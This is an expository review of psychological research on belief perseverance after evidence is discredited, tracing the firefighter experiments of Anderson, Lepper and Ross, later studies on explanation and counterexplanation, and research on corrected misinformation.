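# Causal Explanation and Belief Perseverance: The Experiments of Anderson, Lepper and Ross

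## What was known before 1980 about beliefs whose evidence is withdrawn

Belief perseverance is the tendency to keep holding a belief after learning that the evidence for it was worthless. Social psychologists began studying it in the laboratory in the 1970s by giving people false information, telling them it was false, and then asking what they believed. Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, applied this method to beliefs about firefighters. The three psychologists, then at Stanford University, gave students two invented case histories suggesting either that firefighters who like risk tend to succeed at the job or that they tend to fail, and afterwards told them that the cases were fictitious. The students largely kept their new beliefs, and those who had written an explanation of the link before they were told kept them more strongly. How much of belief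 perseverance comes from such explanations is still unresolved. Experiments in the five years before the paper had suggested that explanations might matter.

In an everyday argument, it is hard to tell whether someone has changed his mind as much as he should. A friend may think that capital punishment deters crime. Someone shows him good evidence against this and rebuts his arguments, but he ends up believing almost exactly what he believed at the start. He may know of other studies that never came up. He may also have good reason to distrust the new evidence, since a person who gave up a well-supported view at every contrary finding would often do worse than one who held on. As Anderson and colleagues point out, an onlooker can usually say only that he should change his view somewhat if the objections have merit.

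The right response is clearer when all the evidence that led a person to a belief turns out to be made up, and she accepts this. Anderson and colleagues argue that her belief should then return to where it stood before she saw the evidence, and they expect most people who think about such norms to agree.

Bayes' rule (not in their paper) makes the standard exact. Under this rule, new evidence multiplies the odds on a belief by the ratio of the probability of seeing that evidence if the belief is true to the probability of seeing it if the belief is false. Someone who starts at even odds and sees evidence that is four times as likely if the belief is true should move to odds of four to one, or 80 percent. If she then learns that an experimenter tossed a coin to decide which evidence to show her, she knows she was equally likely to see it whether the belief is true or false. The ratio was therefore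 one, and she should return to 50 percent. If she drops only to 70 percent, her confidence is 20 points higher than the evidence justifies.

Discrediting a piece of evidence, in this sense, shows that it has no value. This does not support the opposite view, so people should return to what they believed before they saw the evidence and go no further. But this standard applies only if they had no other evidence and really believe that the discredited evidence was worthless. To use the standard, an experimenter has to create a belief more or less from nothing and then take away its support in a way that people accept.

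### The debriefing paradigm

Researchers who deceive people in an experiment normally tell them the truth at the end, a step psychologists call debriefing. Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, made debriefing part of the experiment itself. Their procedure is now known as the debriefing paradigm.

Each participant first tried to tell authentic suicide notes from inauthentic ones, a task the experimenters described as a measure of social sensitivity and empathy. The task was novel, so participants could have had little idea beforehand of how good they were at it. The experimenters then told each participant that she had succeeded or failed, a verdict they had fixed in advance. In the debriefing, participants learned that the verdict had been chosen at random and had nothing to do with their answers. They then rated their own abilities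 and predicted how well they would do at the task in future.

Chance alone decided which participants were told they had succeeded, so the two groups should have started with the same view of themselves on average, and there is no need to know what any single participant thought of herself at the outset. Once the verdicts are discredited, the groups' views should match again. Any reliable gap that remains after debriefing is perseverance. Half of the participants received no debriefing before they gave their ratings, and their answers show how wide the gap was while people still believed the verdicts.

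A gap remained among the debriefed participants too. According to Anderson and colleagues, two of whom had run the original study, these participants understood and accepted the debriefing, but the discredited verdict still strongly influenced their ratings and predictions. Ross and colleagues ran two experiments with a total of 60 high-school students and 144 undergraduates, all female.

The second experiment added observers, who watched and overheard both the false verdict and the debriefing. They too went on judging the participant by a result they knew to be meaningless. Observers have no stake in a stranger's score, so their judgments call for an explanation in terms of how people process information about a person, rather than vanity or wounded pride. Pride may still add something when participants judge themselves, since a woman who has just heard that she is unusually perceptive about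 other people has a motive to keep believing it.

Ross and colleagues also compared two ways of debriefing. The standard "outcome" version told participants that their result had been random. A "process" version also explained perseverance itself, including how an impression can outlast its evidence. The process version was generally enough to remove the false self-perceptions, which suggested that ordinary debriefing had not addressed everything that sustained them. Another possible explanation is that participants who had just heard about a mental error adjusted their ratings to avoid being caught committing it. Still, the contrast suggested looking for a mental process, something participants had done with the feedback before they learned that it was false.

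The finding was awkward for psychologists, who relied, and still rely, on debriefing to undo the effects of deception. Miketta (2018), in *The Perseverance of Adverse Experimental Effects After Post-Experimental Debriefings and Interventions*, found that debriefing failed to undo the harm of false negative feedback and that the after-effects lasted a day or longer.

Two further Stanford studies, unpublished when Anderson and colleagues cited them, also found that impressions persisted after the evidence for them was discredited. Jennings, Lepper and Ross studied people's impressions of their own persuasiveness, and Lepper, Ross and Lau studied impressions of ability at logical reasoning. Both used more natural settings and more natural ways of discrediting the first impression. This matters because the effect might otherwise depend on the oddity of hearing an experimenter admit to lying,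 when a participant could reasonably wonder which statement was the lie.

### Two clues that pointed to explanation

None of this shows what remains after the evidence is withdrawn. One clue came from a study of how explaining an event affects how likely it seems. Ross, Lepper, Strack and Steinmetz (1977) gave people detailed case histories of psychiatric patients and asked them to explain why a particular event might have happened later in the patient's life. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, list suicide and contributing to the Peace Corps, the American volunteer programme, as two of the events. Some participants believed that the event had really happened and learned that it was hypothetical only after explaining it. Others knew from the outset. Both groups then judged the patient more likely to do what they had explained.

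A sceptic could argue that participants in the suicide-note experiments still trusted the feedback a little after the debriefing. That objection does not apply to the participants who knew from the outset that the event was hypothetical, because they had no report to trust. Their case history was the same whichever event they explained, so the explanation they had just written seems to have influenced their judgments.

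The usual account of why explaining an event makes it seem more likely draws on the availability heuristic, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1973. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily examples of it come to mind. A long clinical history probably contains details consistent with more than one future. Someone who has to explain a suicide searches the history for isolation and despair, while someone who has to explain a contribution to the Peace Corps looks for signs of generosity. Afterwards, reasons for the explained event come to mind more easily than reasons for other outcomes. Hirt and Markman make the general point that people rely on what is accessible when they make a judgment and don't allow for the task that made it accessible.

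Carroll (1978) found a similar effect with political elections. Fischhoff's (1975) hindsight research had shown that people who know an outcome tend to think it was likely, or even inevitable, all along. Anderson and colleagues took his results as a further sign that causal explanation can change how likely an outcome seems, though the link is weaker because Fischhoff told participants an outcome without asking them to explain it.

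The other clue came from *Information Processing and the Perseverance of Discredited Self-Perceptions* (1979), in which Fleming and Arrowood distracted people from explaining the false feedback they had received. Those people showed no perseverance once the feedback was discredited. Participants in the 1977 study had explained on request, but nobody had asked the 1975 participants to explain anything. The 1979 result suggests that the 1975 participants' perseverance may have depended on explanations they produced on their own.

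Distraction, however, disrupts more than explanation. A person occupied with another task cannot work out why she failed, but she also cannot brood on the failure or search her memory for earlier ones, and she may take in less of the feedback. Any of these effects could weaken the belief. The result is therefore consistent with the idea that explanation sustains discredited beliefs, but also with the idea that some other kind of thinking about the feedback does.

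### The explanation hypothesis

Anderson and colleagues do not cite the distraction study. They reached the same idea through the 1977 result, Fischhoff's work and attribution theory, the branch of social psychology that studies how people work out the causes of behaviour. Its main theorists, Fritz Heider and Harold Kelley, had portrayed ordinary people as looking for causes whenever an event or a pattern catches their attention. This habit is useful because it organises the social world, but it may also help beliefs survive after their evidence is withdrawn.

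In their example, fossils prompt a scientist to explain why early humans might have lived in a certain region. The fossils later turn out to be worthless as evidence, but the scientist still thinks that early humans probably lived there. Suppose the explanation was that the region had fresh water and plenty of game. Losing the fossils removes the reason for asking why people settled there, but the water and game still make settlement look likely.

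The hypothesis is that a causal explanation, an account of why something would be so rather than a restatement of the data, becomes independent of the data that gave rise to it. People build the explanation to fit what they have seen, so it favours one conclusion from the start. It still implies that conclusion after debriefing, which removes the data but not the explanation.

The hypothesis also assumes, as Anderson and colleagues acknowledge, that debriefed people mostly do not try to explain the opposite outcome. The scientist could reflect that the region was also cold, or full of predators, and the two explanations might then cancel out. The proposed reason people don't do this is that explaining takes effort, which they make when something salient or unexpected prompts them to. Learning that a result was fictitious gives them no opposite result to explain.

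The hypothesis fits the 1975 experiments well. A participant who hears that she did badly with the suicide notes might recall that she has never been quick to notice a friend's distress. When she learns that the score was random, she still has that memory, and so still has a reason to think she is poor at such tasks. An observer can build a similar explanation from the participant's manner during the task. This account is a reconstruction, because the 1975 experiments did not control what anyone explained. A belief that survives in this way is not always foolish. The memory may be real evidence that she had overlooked, and Anderson and colleagues grant that a lasting change of mind can then be quite appropriate.

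### What nobody had tested

By the end of the 1970s, all the evidence that beliefs persevere after total discrediting concerned beliefs about particular people, such as one's own sensitivity or another person's persuasiveness. Anderson and colleagues knew of no experiment on what they called social theories, which are beliefs about how two features of people or their behaviour go together. The argument about capital punishment concerns roughly this sort of general relationship, as do many beliefs that matter for policy or hiring. It was not obvious that the earlier findings would carry over. People have a lifetime of memories that can support either a flattering or an unflattering view of themselves, and these memories may sustain a false self-impression. They have much less in memory to support a belief about a relationship they have never considered before.

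The earlier studies had also begun with fairly persuasive evidence. Participants in the suicide-note experiments had attempted the task themselves and received what looked like a direct measurement of their performance. Outside the laboratory, the beliefs most likely to be decisively refuted are tentative ones formed hastily from an example or two. If people abandoned such beliefs as soon as the evidence was discredited, perseverance would be a narrower problem than the 1975 results suggested. If the beliefs survived, perseverance could not require strong evidence or emotional commitment.

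No one had studied how explanation affects the survival of a social theory, either. The 1977 study had people explain single events in a patient's life, and the distraction study concerned people's views of themselves. The direct test was to have some people, but not others, write an explanation of a general relationship, then discredit the evidence for both groups and compare their remaining beliefs. Anderson and colleagues chose the link between risk-taking and success as a firefighter, which had little personal relevance to Stanford undergraduates. They kept the support for it weak by giving the students only two cases, one successful firefighter and one unsuccessful one.

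## Anderson's follow-up studies, 1982 to 1996

In the 1980 firefighter experiments, some students kept part of their new belief after the debriefing even though nobody had asked them to explain it. They may well have explained it to themselves, but the same could be said of any belief that survives, so the explanation hypothesis needs to make further predictions. It might predict which kinds of evidence prompt people to look for causes, or how many reasons someone with a persistent belief can give when asked. Craig Anderson, who had moved from Stanford to Rice University by the time the 1980 paper appeared, investigated both ideas. He also tested ways of correcting beliefs that outlast their evidence.

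### Case histories and statistics

Anderson's *Abstract and Concrete Data in the Perseverance of Social Theories* (1983) dealt with the kind of evidence behind a belief. Concrete data are individual case histories, like those of the two firefighters in the 1980 study, while abstract data are statistical summaries of many cases.

A case history gives its reader plenty of material for an explanation. The case histories in the 1980 study gave each firefighter's age, marital status and hobbies, along with his reasons, in his own words, for choosing a risky or a cautious course. A reader who learns that a risk-taker went on to succeed can easily imagine him entering a burning house while a more careful colleague waits for orders. If she reads instead that 60 percent of successful firefighters prefer risky choices, compared with 40 percent of unsuccessful ones, she can believe it without wondering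 why, and if she does wonder, she has to come up with the whole explanation herself.

The summary is much better evidence, though. An example with invented figures shows how much better, using Bayes' rule. Suppose that either 60 percent of successful firefighters and 40 percent of unsuccessful ones like risk, or the percentages are reversed, and that both possibilities are equally likely at the start. Someone reads about one successful firefighter who likes risk and one unsuccessful firefighter who does not. The chance of drawing such a pair is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 if risk-taking goes with success, and 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 if it goes with failure. The ratio is 2.25, so she should be about 69 percent confident that risk-taking goes with success.

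She might next see a summary of 50 successful and 50 unsuccessful firefighters, in which 30 of the successful ones and 20 of the unsuccessful ones like risk. Each firefighter who fits the positive link multiplies the odds in its favor by 1.5, and each one who does not fit divides them by 1.5. Sixty fit and forty do not, so the odds rise by a factor of 1.5 to the twentieth power, or about 3,300, and she should be almost certain that the link is positive.

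Both beliefs should return to even odds once the reader learns that an experimenter made the evidence up. But the explanation hypothesis predicts that the case histories will leave the more stubborn belief, because their reader is more likely to have explained the link. The weaker kind of evidence did leave the belief that was harder to dislodge, as the subtitle of Anderson's paper, *When Weak Data Lead to Unshakeable Beliefs*, indicates. "Unshakeable" overstates the result, since Anderson had tested two ways of weakening such beliefs a year earlier, with some success.

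A difference between case histories and statistics fits the explanation hypothesis, but the two kinds of data also differ in other ways. Readers may remember a firefighter and his hobbies longer than a percentage. They may also picture the next firefighter as similar to him without having any theory of why risk-taking helps.

Vividness alone does not seem to explain why case histories might have an advantage over statistics after the evidence is discredited. *The Temporal Effects of Story and Statistical Evidence on Belief Change* reports an experiment that varied both the kind of evidence and how vivid it was. Statistics persuaded readers more than stories did, and vivid statistics were still persuasive a week later. The experiment did not test what happens when someone retracts the evidence, but it counts against the idea that stories are generally more persuasive than statistics. If case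 histories do have an advantage after discrediting, it probably comes from something more specific.

Hirt and Markman cite a 1983 study in which Anderson found that people were still more confident in a social theory a week after they had explained it. Most experiments in the debriefing paradigm measure beliefs within the same session, when participants have just read the material and written about it. After a week, they have presumably forgotten much of the detail. The result suggests that explaining leaves something lasting in memory, though people might remember only the conclusion, that risk-takers make good firefighters, and not the reasons they gave for it.

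### Counting the arguments

In *Argument Availability as a Mediator of Social Theory Perseverance*, Anderson, New and Speer (1985) set out to measure people's reasons for a belief in order to test whether those reasons sustain it. They proposed that a belief may depend on argument availability, meaning how readily a person can produce causal arguments for one relationship compared with arguments for its opposite. If so, knowing that someone has an explanation is not enough to predict what they believe. A student who can think of two good reasons why risk-takers would succeed and two equally good reasons why they would fail should be undecided. A student with two reasons on one side and none on the other should lean heavily to that side, even after the data have been discredited.

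Participants read case histories that suggested either a positive or a negative relationship between risk preference and ability as a firefighter. The experimenters told half of the participants that the cases were fictitious. Everyone then stated their own belief about the relationship and afterwards wrote explanations of both possible relationships.

The beliefs persevered, and participants whose case histories had favoured one relationship had more arguments available for that relationship. Among participants in the same condition, who had read the same cases and received the same debriefing or lack of one, those with more arguments for one side also tended to believe that side more. This correlation matters because the case histories could have changed beliefs and arguments separately, producing differences between the groups even if the two were unrelated.

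Anderson and colleagues then used a covariance analysis to find out whether the arguments could account for all of the perseverance. This kind of analysis estimates how far apart two groups would be in their beliefs if they had the same arguments available. It starts from the slope that links arguments to beliefs among people in the same condition, and uses that slope to subtract the part of the gap between groups that goes with their difference in arguments:

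remaining gap = gap in belief − (slope × gap in arguments)

In an invented example, participants who read positive cases score 40 points higher on a belief scale after debriefing than those who read negative cases. Their net number of arguments for the positive relationship is also higher by 1.5. Within each condition, each extra argument goes with 10 more points of belief, so the arguments account for 15 of the 40 points, leaving 25 unexplained. In the real experiment too, argument availability did not account for all of the perseverance effect.

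Something besides causal argument may keep discredited beliefs alive, but part of the apparent remainder may come from poor measurement. A written explanation is a rough measure of what a person has in mind, because some participants write little when they are tired and others pad their answers. Random error of this sort flattens the slope, so the analysis subtracts too little. If error had reduced the slope in the example to 60 percent of its true value, the true slope would be nearly 17 points per argument, and the arguments would account for 25 of the 40 points instead of 15.

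The order of the tasks creates an error in the opposite direction. Participants stated their beliefs before they wrote their explanations. Someone who has just said that risk-takers make better firefighters may try harder to explain why, or may find those reasons easier to think of. To the extent that beliefs produced the arguments in this way, the analysis would overstate how much the arguments caused beliefs to persevere.

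Still, there was a good reason to measure beliefs before asking for explanations. People who first write explanations of both relationships have considered the opposite of what they believe, and that can change the belief being measured. Neither order therefore gives an unambiguous result. The 1985 results make it hard to maintain that causal arguments have nothing to do with perseverance, but they don't establish how much of it those arguments account for, and an estimate from the covariance analysis could be too high or too low.

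### Explaining the other side

In *Inoculation and counterexplanation* (1982), Anderson tested two techniques for weakening discredited beliefs. Both assume that people keep such a belief because they have reasons only for one side, so supplying reasons for the other side should weaken it. Siebert and Siebert (2023) describe both techniques in *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*. In counterexplanation, which follows the retraction, participants imagine evidence for an alternative hypothesis and try to explain why it might be true. In inoculation, participants explain every possible relationship before they see the data, and so discover how easily they could have explained any result. The name "inoculation" comes from William McGuire's work on resistance to persuasion, although Anderson's version does not warn participants that anyone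 may mislead them.

Counterexplanation and inoculation both reduced perseverance, but probably in different ways. A student who has just explained why cautious firefighters might succeed, and also why they might fail, has good reason to find two case histories less convincing. She may form a weaker belief to begin with, and so have less to give up when the experimenter discredits the cases. Inoculation may therefore improve how people treat weak evidence, such as two case histories, rather than how they give up a belief. Researchers can tell these effects apart by measuring how strongly inoculated students believe in the relationship before any debriefing.

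The success of counterexplanation is weaker evidence for the explanation hypothesis than it seems. Counterexplanation looks like the more direct test because it works on a belief that has already formed, but a good argument for the opposite view should lower someone's confidence whether her belief rested on a causal explanation, a vivid memory or lingering trust in the data. The result shows that people can be persuaded by causal arguments they produce themselves, but it is much less informative about what had sustained the belief.

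Participants asked to explain one relationship and then its opposite might also reasonably infer that the experimenter wants a moderate answer. Hirt and Markman cite a 1984 paper by Lord, Lepper and Preston that gives arguments and data against this interpretation of such instructions.

A recent experiment by Siebert and Siebert with 251 participants gives an idea of the size of the effect. They asked for opinions four times, starting before participants saw any misinformation, so they could check how close each technique brought people to their original opinions. Counterexplanation had a medium-sized effect. They left out inoculation because they thought it impractical for people to work out explanations for every possibility before reading anything, including the many things that turn out to be true. Counterexplanation is also hard work, and asking for too many reasons can backfire, as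 one of the experiments in *Belief Perseverance* showed.

The simplest explanation for why explaining the opposite helps is that people then have arguments on both sides and settle somewhere in between. Hirt and Markman saw that experiments with only two possible outcomes could not test this, because a person who averages the two explanations and a person who is merely confused will both end up near the middle. They turned to events with more than two outcomes, such as a pupil's move from special education into an ordinary class, after which the pupil might do better, do worse or stay the same. If people only average their two explanations, those who explain an improvement and then no change should end up more hopeful than those who explain a decline and then no change.

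The results pointed to a different process, in which explaining a second outcome led participants to consider further possibilities that nobody had mentioned. This reduced the bias even when the second outcome was not the opposite of the first, as long as it seemed plausible. This suggests that counting the arguments someone has written down will miss part of what changes her mind. She may start to doubt that the first explanation proved much once she finds that another outcome was easy to explain.

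The remedies all start from an existing belief, but Anderson and Sechler (1986) studied how explanation can create one. Their topics included the effect of watching violence on television, and participants who explained a hypothetical relationship came to think it more likely to be true. Hirt and Markman add that the effect extended to participants' later evaluations, and that explaining the opposite relationship reduced it. These results extend the 1977 finding about psychiatric patients from single events to social theories. Because the relationship was hypothetical, lingering trust in a false report again cannot explain the effect.

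Explaining a belief may strengthen its perseverance for reasons other than the causal content of the explanation. Derek Koehler argued in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991) that people who explain a hypothesis temporarily treat it as true and assess how well it fits the evidence. This changes what information they look for and how they interpret the evidence, at the expense of alternative hypotheses. In Koehler's view, any task that makes people treat a hypothesis as true is enough to raise their confidence in it. If so, a student who believed the firefighter cases for ten minutes has gone through much of the same process, even if she never asked why the link should hold. Writing an explanation would then strengthen perseverance partly by making her treat the hypothesis as true for longer.

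### New data and better arguments

A debriefing removes evidence without replacing it, but outside the laboratory people more often meet new evidence that conflicts with their beliefs. Anderson and Kellam (1992) studied the firefighter question under conditions closer to this in *Belief perseverance, biased assimilation, and covariation detection*. They shaped participants' initial beliefs with a hypothetical explanation task, then had them evaluate new data showing either a clearly positive or a clearly negative relation between risk preference and ability.

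Explaining a hypothetical relationship provides no evidence about firefighters, so two people who have explained opposite relationships should, on average, draw the same conclusion from the same new data. They might fail to do so because they read the data correctly but add them to an unjustified initial belief. Or they might misread the data as supporting what they already believe, which psychologists call biased assimilation. More data of the same kind will gradually outweigh an unjustified initial belief, but a person who misreads each new study can stay wrong for a long time.

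Slusher and Anderson (1996) found biased evaluation of this sort for one kind of argument but not for another. Every participant read arguments that casual contact cannot transmit AIDS, which is correct. Tobin and Weary (2008), in *The Effects of Causal Uncertainty, Causal Importance, and Initial Attitude on Attention*, write that the causal arguments explained how AIDS is transmitted, while the non-causal ones gave data showing no association between AIDS and casual contact. Beliefs changed more among people who read the causal arguments, with or without the data, than among people who read the data alone.

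Tobin and Raymundo (2009), in *Persuasion by Causal Arguments*, also report that the causal arguments worked by making explanations available, as the 1985 account of argument availability would predict. They found that participants who initially disagreed with the message discounted the non-causal evidence but not the causal evidence. A statistic is perhaps easier to dismiss, since a reader can always suppose that the researchers missed some cases. An account of how the virus passes from one person to another gives the reader less to dismiss and something to use when she next thinks about the question.

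This is the most useful result in the series for anyone who has to correct a false belief, but it is also the furthest from the original problem, because nobody withdrew any evidence and the experiment therefore concerns persuasion. The participants may have been reasonable, since knowing the mechanism is excellent evidence about transmission and rules out cases that a survey might have missed. People who respond more to an explanation than to a correlation are not necessarily making the mistake that made the firefighter beliefs persist.

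People also do not always examine a causal argument closely. Tobin and Raymundo gave students an expert's case against a longer spring break. Some students read that a longer break would raise stress and lower grades, and others read that it would lead to more oversleeping and less checking of e-mail. Each claim came with a causal explanation. The serious consequences persuaded students more than the trivial ones only when the students had learned that the expert was good at identifying causes.

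## Later tests and rival accounts, 1985 to 2026

In *The Transparency of Denial* (1985), Wegner, Coulton and Wenzlaff challenged the usual reading of the debriefing experiments, which relies on people having time to explain a report while they believe it. They told some participants, before giving them feedback on a task, that the feedback would be false. These participants had no obvious reason to explain the feedback, but it still influenced their judgments, much as it influenced people who learned the truth only afterwards.

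In their rival account, a belief can persist without a causal explanation, because understanding a denial requires thinking about the claim being denied. To understand that a good score means nothing, a person has to think about the good score, and that thought affects her judgment even though she knows the score is false.

The briefing result counts against the idea that people explain the data because they trust them. Explanation could still play a part, since people can explain things they know to be untrue, as participants in the 1977 study did with hypothetical events in a patient's life. But those participants were instructed to do so, and it is hard to see why many people would spontaneously explain a score they already knew to be meaningless. The result fits better with Koehler's view that treating a claim as true for a moment is enough to raise confidence in it.

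However, seeing through denials cannot fully explain the firefighter beliefs. The 1980 case histories included each firefighter's answers to a test that asked him to choose between risky and cautious options. In the second of their 1980 experiments, Anderson, Lepper and Ross asked students how much more often successful firefighters than unsuccessful ones would choose the risky option on new items from this test. Without a debriefing, the average answers of students who had read the positive cases and students who had read the negative cases differed by 81 percentage points. After a debriefing, the gap was 36 points among students who had written no explanation and 68 among those who had written one.

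If people disbelieve denials, that might explain the 36 points but not the other 32, because both debriefed groups heard the same denial. The figures are imprecise, because each condition had only ten students. The experiment also measured the students' beliefs in two other ways, and on one of these the effect of explaining was not significant by itself. Still, the comparison suggests that both accounts could be right, each about a different part of the effect.

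### Whose reasons, and how easily they came

Davies (1997), in *Belief Persistence after Evidential Discrediting*, had some participants generate their own explanations for the outcomes of events and gave others explanations to read. After he discredited the outcomes, those who had generated their own explanations continued to believe in the outcomes more strongly. This counts against the view that an explanation sustains a belief simply because it still implies the conclusion, because in that case it should not matter who thought of the explanation.

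This could have several causes. People usually remember what they have produced better than what they have read. They also build explanations out of things they already believe, so their own reasons may convince them more than a stranger's. Composing an explanation takes effort, which may keep a person treating the outcome as true for longer. This last possibility would again favour Koehler's account. Davies studied the outcomes of events, so extending the result to beliefs about firefighters in general is an inference.

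Nestler's *Belief Perseverance* (2010), which varied the number of reasons people had to give, is harder to reconcile with the simple version of the hypothesis. In the first of two experiments, participants listed either few or many reasons for an outcome they had read about. After debriefing, those who had listed many thought the outcome less likely than those who had listed few did, and showed no perseverance. In the second experiment, participants listed reasons for an alternative outcome, and those who had listed many persevered more in believing the original outcome than those who had listed few or none.

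If perseverance depended on how many reasons a person still had in mind, both results would have been the opposite. The proposed explanation is that people also notice how hard it was to find the reasons. Norbert Schwarz and colleagues had shown this in 1991 by asking people to recall either six or twelve occasions on which they had been assertive. Those who recalled twelve had more evidence of their assertiveness, but rated themselves less assertive. Six examples come easily, but by the tenth a person is struggling and may conclude that a really assertive person would find it easier.

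The same inference would explain Nestler's results. A participant who has to list many reasons for the alternative finds the first two quickly and then struggles to think of more. She takes the difficulty as a sign that the alternative is not very plausible, so she becomes more confident in the original outcome.

This can be reconciled with Anderson's 1985 finding that people with more arguments for a relationship believed in it more, if belief depends on how readily reasons come to mind. Anderson's participants wrote down whatever arguments they had, so a long list probably meant that arguments came easily, whereas Nestler's participants had to reach a set number. The number of arguments is therefore only sometimes a good measure of how readily they come to mind. This account refines the idea of argument availability, but it weakens the view that an explanation remains after debriefing and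 sustains the belief by itself.

### The firefighters again in 2023

Siebert and Siebert applied these questions to the original topic. Their 366 participants, most recruited in the United Kingdom, read a page and a half about an invented study and two invented firefighters, all suggesting that risk-takers make better firefighters. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means no relationship, participants' average opinion rose from 4.26 before reading to 5.55 after. When they learned that the study had never taken place, the average fell only to 5.10, so about two thirds of the change remained.

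By the researchers' criterion, 68.5 percent of the participants showed belief perseverance. The criterion was fairly loose, because it counted anyone whose opinion stayed at least 0.2 points above its starting level after the retraction, and each measurement used different questions. The averages are better evidence, and they show that a short text on a subject few people care about can still have a lasting effect on their opinions after a plain retraction.

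The 251 participants who persevered then received one of three treatments or an unrelated questionnaire. One group had to write at least three arguments for the opposite relationship, as in Anderson's counterexplanation. A second group read three such arguments, a treatment called counter-speech. The third received awareness training, a short text that described belief perseverance, illustrated it with an example and warned against it.

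| Treatment | Final opinion compared with the starting opinion | Effect size against the questionnaire group (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated questionnaire | 1.19 points higher | none |
| Counterexplanation | 0.78 points higher | 0.43 |
| Awareness training | 0.76 points higher | 0.44 |
| Counter-speech | 0.12 points lower | 1.36 |

Reading arguments therefore worked far better than writing them, which seems to be the reverse of what Davies found. Siebert and Siebert suggest that some people in the counterexplanation group did not make the effort, or tried and found causal arguments hard to produce, but the study measured neither effort nor difficulty. Nestler's results raise another possibility, that writing three arguments was enough to make the opposite view feel strained. Davies's participants had an easier task because they were explaining an outcome they had been told about and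 had no reason yet to resist it.

Counter-speech may also have worked by ordinary persuasion. A good argument for the other side can push people past the point where they started. The group's final average was slightly below its starting level, though the difference was small enough to be chance. A treatment might restore the average to its starting level by giving people a new unsupported belief that cancels the old one.

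The result for awareness training is more interesting for the explanation hypothesis. The training contained no arguments about firefighters, so it left participants with the same one-sided set of reasons, yet it helped about as much as counterexplanation. Perhaps people can discount their own reasons once they know why they have them. However, participants also read that the invented study should not influence their opinion, and some may have changed their answers only to comply.

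Another rival explanation is self-enhancement, the wish to think well of oneself, which does affect perseverance in beliefs about one's own ability. After a false success on a word task is discredited, the test-taker and an observer persist equally in believing that the test-taker is good at it. After a false failure is discredited, the test-taker's belief in her ability recovers more than the observer's does. But believing that cautious people make poor firefighters doesn't help undergraduates think well of themselves, so self-enhancement is unlikely to explain why they keep that belief. Students might still want to look consistent, but Anderson and colleagues replied that before the debriefing their students had described only the relationship in the two cases, without committing themselves to a view about firefighters in general. An earlier unpublished study by Anderson and Ross had also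 found perseverance when nobody asked for such a description.

The 2023 study replicates only part of the original. Everyone read the positive version, so there was no group with the opposite belief for comparison, and some of the change could have come from thinking about firefighters for twenty minutes. More importantly, Siebert and Siebert did not compare people who explained the false relationship with people who did not. Their study supports the claim that beliefs about firefighters outlast the evidence for them, and this support is useful because it comes from a new laboratory. The five earlier papers they cite for the firefighter materials all have Anderson as an author. But the study does not test the 1980 claim about explanation, which rests heavily on the forty debriefed students in the second experiment. The obvious next step would be to run the same comparison with several hundred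 people. Greenspan and Loftus (2022) point out that there is also little research on debriefing in general.

### Corrected news stories

Recent research on discredited information is mostly about the continued influence effect, in which people keep using misinformation in their reasoning after it has been corrected. In a typical experiment, people read a news story as a series of short messages. *Exploring factors that mitigate the continued influence of misinformation* (Kan, Pizzonia and colleagues, 2021) describes one of the first such experiments, by Wilkes and Leatherbarrow, about a warehouse fire. The fifth of thirteen messages said that there were paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and the twelfth said that the closet had been empty. When later asked about such things as the toxic fumes, about 30 percent of readers still referred to the burning paint. Nearly all of these readers could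 recall the correction.

The usual explanation is that readers build a mental model of the event's causes and effects. When a correction removes the paint from the story, the fire no longer has a cause. Readers dislike this gap, so they keep using a cause they know is false. If this is right, a correction should work better when it supplies a new cause, such as arson.

Kan and colleagues tested this in three experiments with students, and an alternative helped in each. In the first, 248 students read an account that initially described the passengers in a minibus accident as elderly, then answered six open questions. Readers who were told only that the information about the passengers had been corrected still referred to old age in an average of 2.78 answers, about as often as readers who saw no correction. When the correction said that the passengers had been schoolchildren, the average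 was about 0.2.

Part of that difference is weak evidence about mental gaps, because a reader who hears that something about the passengers was wrong cannot tell what it was, and so has hardly received a correction. When the correction named the error but gave no alternative, the average was 0.81. The fair comparison is between 0.81 and 0.20, which shows a real but much smaller benefit from giving an alternative.

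The gap also probably does not have to be causal. The passengers' age, for example, did not cause the accident. In the third experiment, about a laundromat fire, some corrections concerned the cause of the fire and others where it spread. Giving readers an alternative reduced their reliance on both kinds of misinformation, by amounts that did not reliably differ, although how completely they replaced the old information depended on which kind it was. People may want a complete story, whether or not the missing piece is a cause.

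The news-story experiments are therefore less like the firefighter experiments than they first appear. In a news story, the misinformation explains the warehouse fire, so correcting it leaves the fire unexplained. That gap can explain why someone goes on blaming the paint. In the firefighter experiments, students explained the misinformation itself, and once they knew that both men were invented, there was nothing left to explain. A causal gap can't account for a student who still thinks risk-takers make better firefighters.

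A simpler explanation for the news-story results is that the original report stays in memory after the correction, and a question about the fire may bring it back automatically because it is familiar. If so, repeating the misinformation while correcting it should make the correction less effective. Wong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, report that most evidence shows the opposite, with reminders making corrections more effective. In their own study, which recorded the eye movements of 74 students, better readers were less susceptible to retracted information. This fits the idea that people have difficulty connecting the correction to the original claim. On either account, people fail to update a story, which can happen even if they never reasoned from the false claim to a general belief.

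Impressions of people are a useful middle case, because the first perseverance experiments in the 1970s dealt with them. In *Did he or didn't he?*, Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues (2025) reported three experiments with about 300 people each. Participants read 27 statements about a man called John, one of which reported something bad and was later retracted. The retracted statement said that John had had an affair with his best friend's wife in the first experiment, kicked his dog in the head in the second, and cut down his neighbours' tree in the third. Only the claim about the dog still lowered opinions of John after it was retracted. The three experiments combined gave no conclusive evidence for or against a lasting effect.

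The researchers expected retracted claims to persist when they cohere with other information, so each list included a second statement that fitted the bad one, such as a visit to the vet with an injured dog. Coherence does not explain the results well, because people in pilot tests thought the tree statements fitted together best and the dog statements least. But before any retraction, the dog claim damaged John's reputation about twice as much as the others. About a fifth of that damage remained after the retraction. About a fifth of the smaller damage from the affair claim also remained, but this amount was too small to distinguish from chance, and no damage remained from the tree claim. The mixed results may reflect a small effect that is easier to detect when the accusation is worse, a possibility Mickelberg and colleagues also raise.

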